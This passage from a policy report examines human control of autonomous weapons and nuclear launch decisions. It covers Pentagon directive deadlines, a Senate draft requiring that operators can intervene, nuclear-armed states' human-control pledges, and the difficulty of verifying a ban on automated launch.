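The 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September, apparently without a public revision. The Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change, so the committees may learn of one before the public does. In June, Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis and warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to trigger incidents. A rival could then exploit the absence of a human veto as well as the delay a veto causes.

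Congress may write its own rules for autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require that operators be able to supervise these weapons and intervene or stop them. This is a monitoring design, and the draft guarantees operators no minimum time to intervene. It would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for nuclear targeting.

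The Pentagon is expanding its use of autonomy. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials had set deadlines for a command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed two months earlier. The department's written rules may not be a good guide to its practice. In an October report by a congressional watchdog, officials acknowledged that AI projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines (NPR, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

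### What nuclear states have promised

Nuclear-armed states have gone further in words. The Arms Control Association has collected their statements:

| State and date | What the statement covers |
|---|---|
| United States, UK and France, 2022 | Human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| United States and China, 2024 | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
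| China, 2025 | Humans take ultimate responsibility, and all relevant weapons stay under human control |
| India, 2026 | Nuclear decisions remain under human control |
| Russia, 2026 | Human judgment plays a decisive role, with strict oversight by the highest leadership |

Pakistan supports the principle and has urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse it. The collection includes no pledge from Israel or North Korea. Russia's statement, in a report for the 2026 review of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, qualifies Schwartz and Horowitz's remark in January that Russia had made no such commitment.

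The differences in wording affect whether a system like Dead Hand would comply. It would arguably satisfy the American–Chinese statement, because a person takes the final decision. It fits less well with the 2022 pledge, because sensors would supply most of the information behind that decision, and with Russia's, because the system takes over when the highest leadership is gone. There is no agreed definition to settle these questions, and the major nuclear powers are not in active talks on how to implement or enforce the principle.

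Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, see modest progress in the pledges and judge that nuclear uses of AI are not currently a Pentagon priority. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. Schwartz and Horowitz propose a binding ban on automated launch, which each signatory would also write into its own law. They also propose sanctions against states caught building automated launch systems.

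They concede that verifying a ban would be extremely hard, if not impossible. Inspectors could watch an officer refuse a launch during an exercise, but they couldn't tell what software would control the missiles the next day. A state that claims to have given up its veto faces the same difficulty in proving it.
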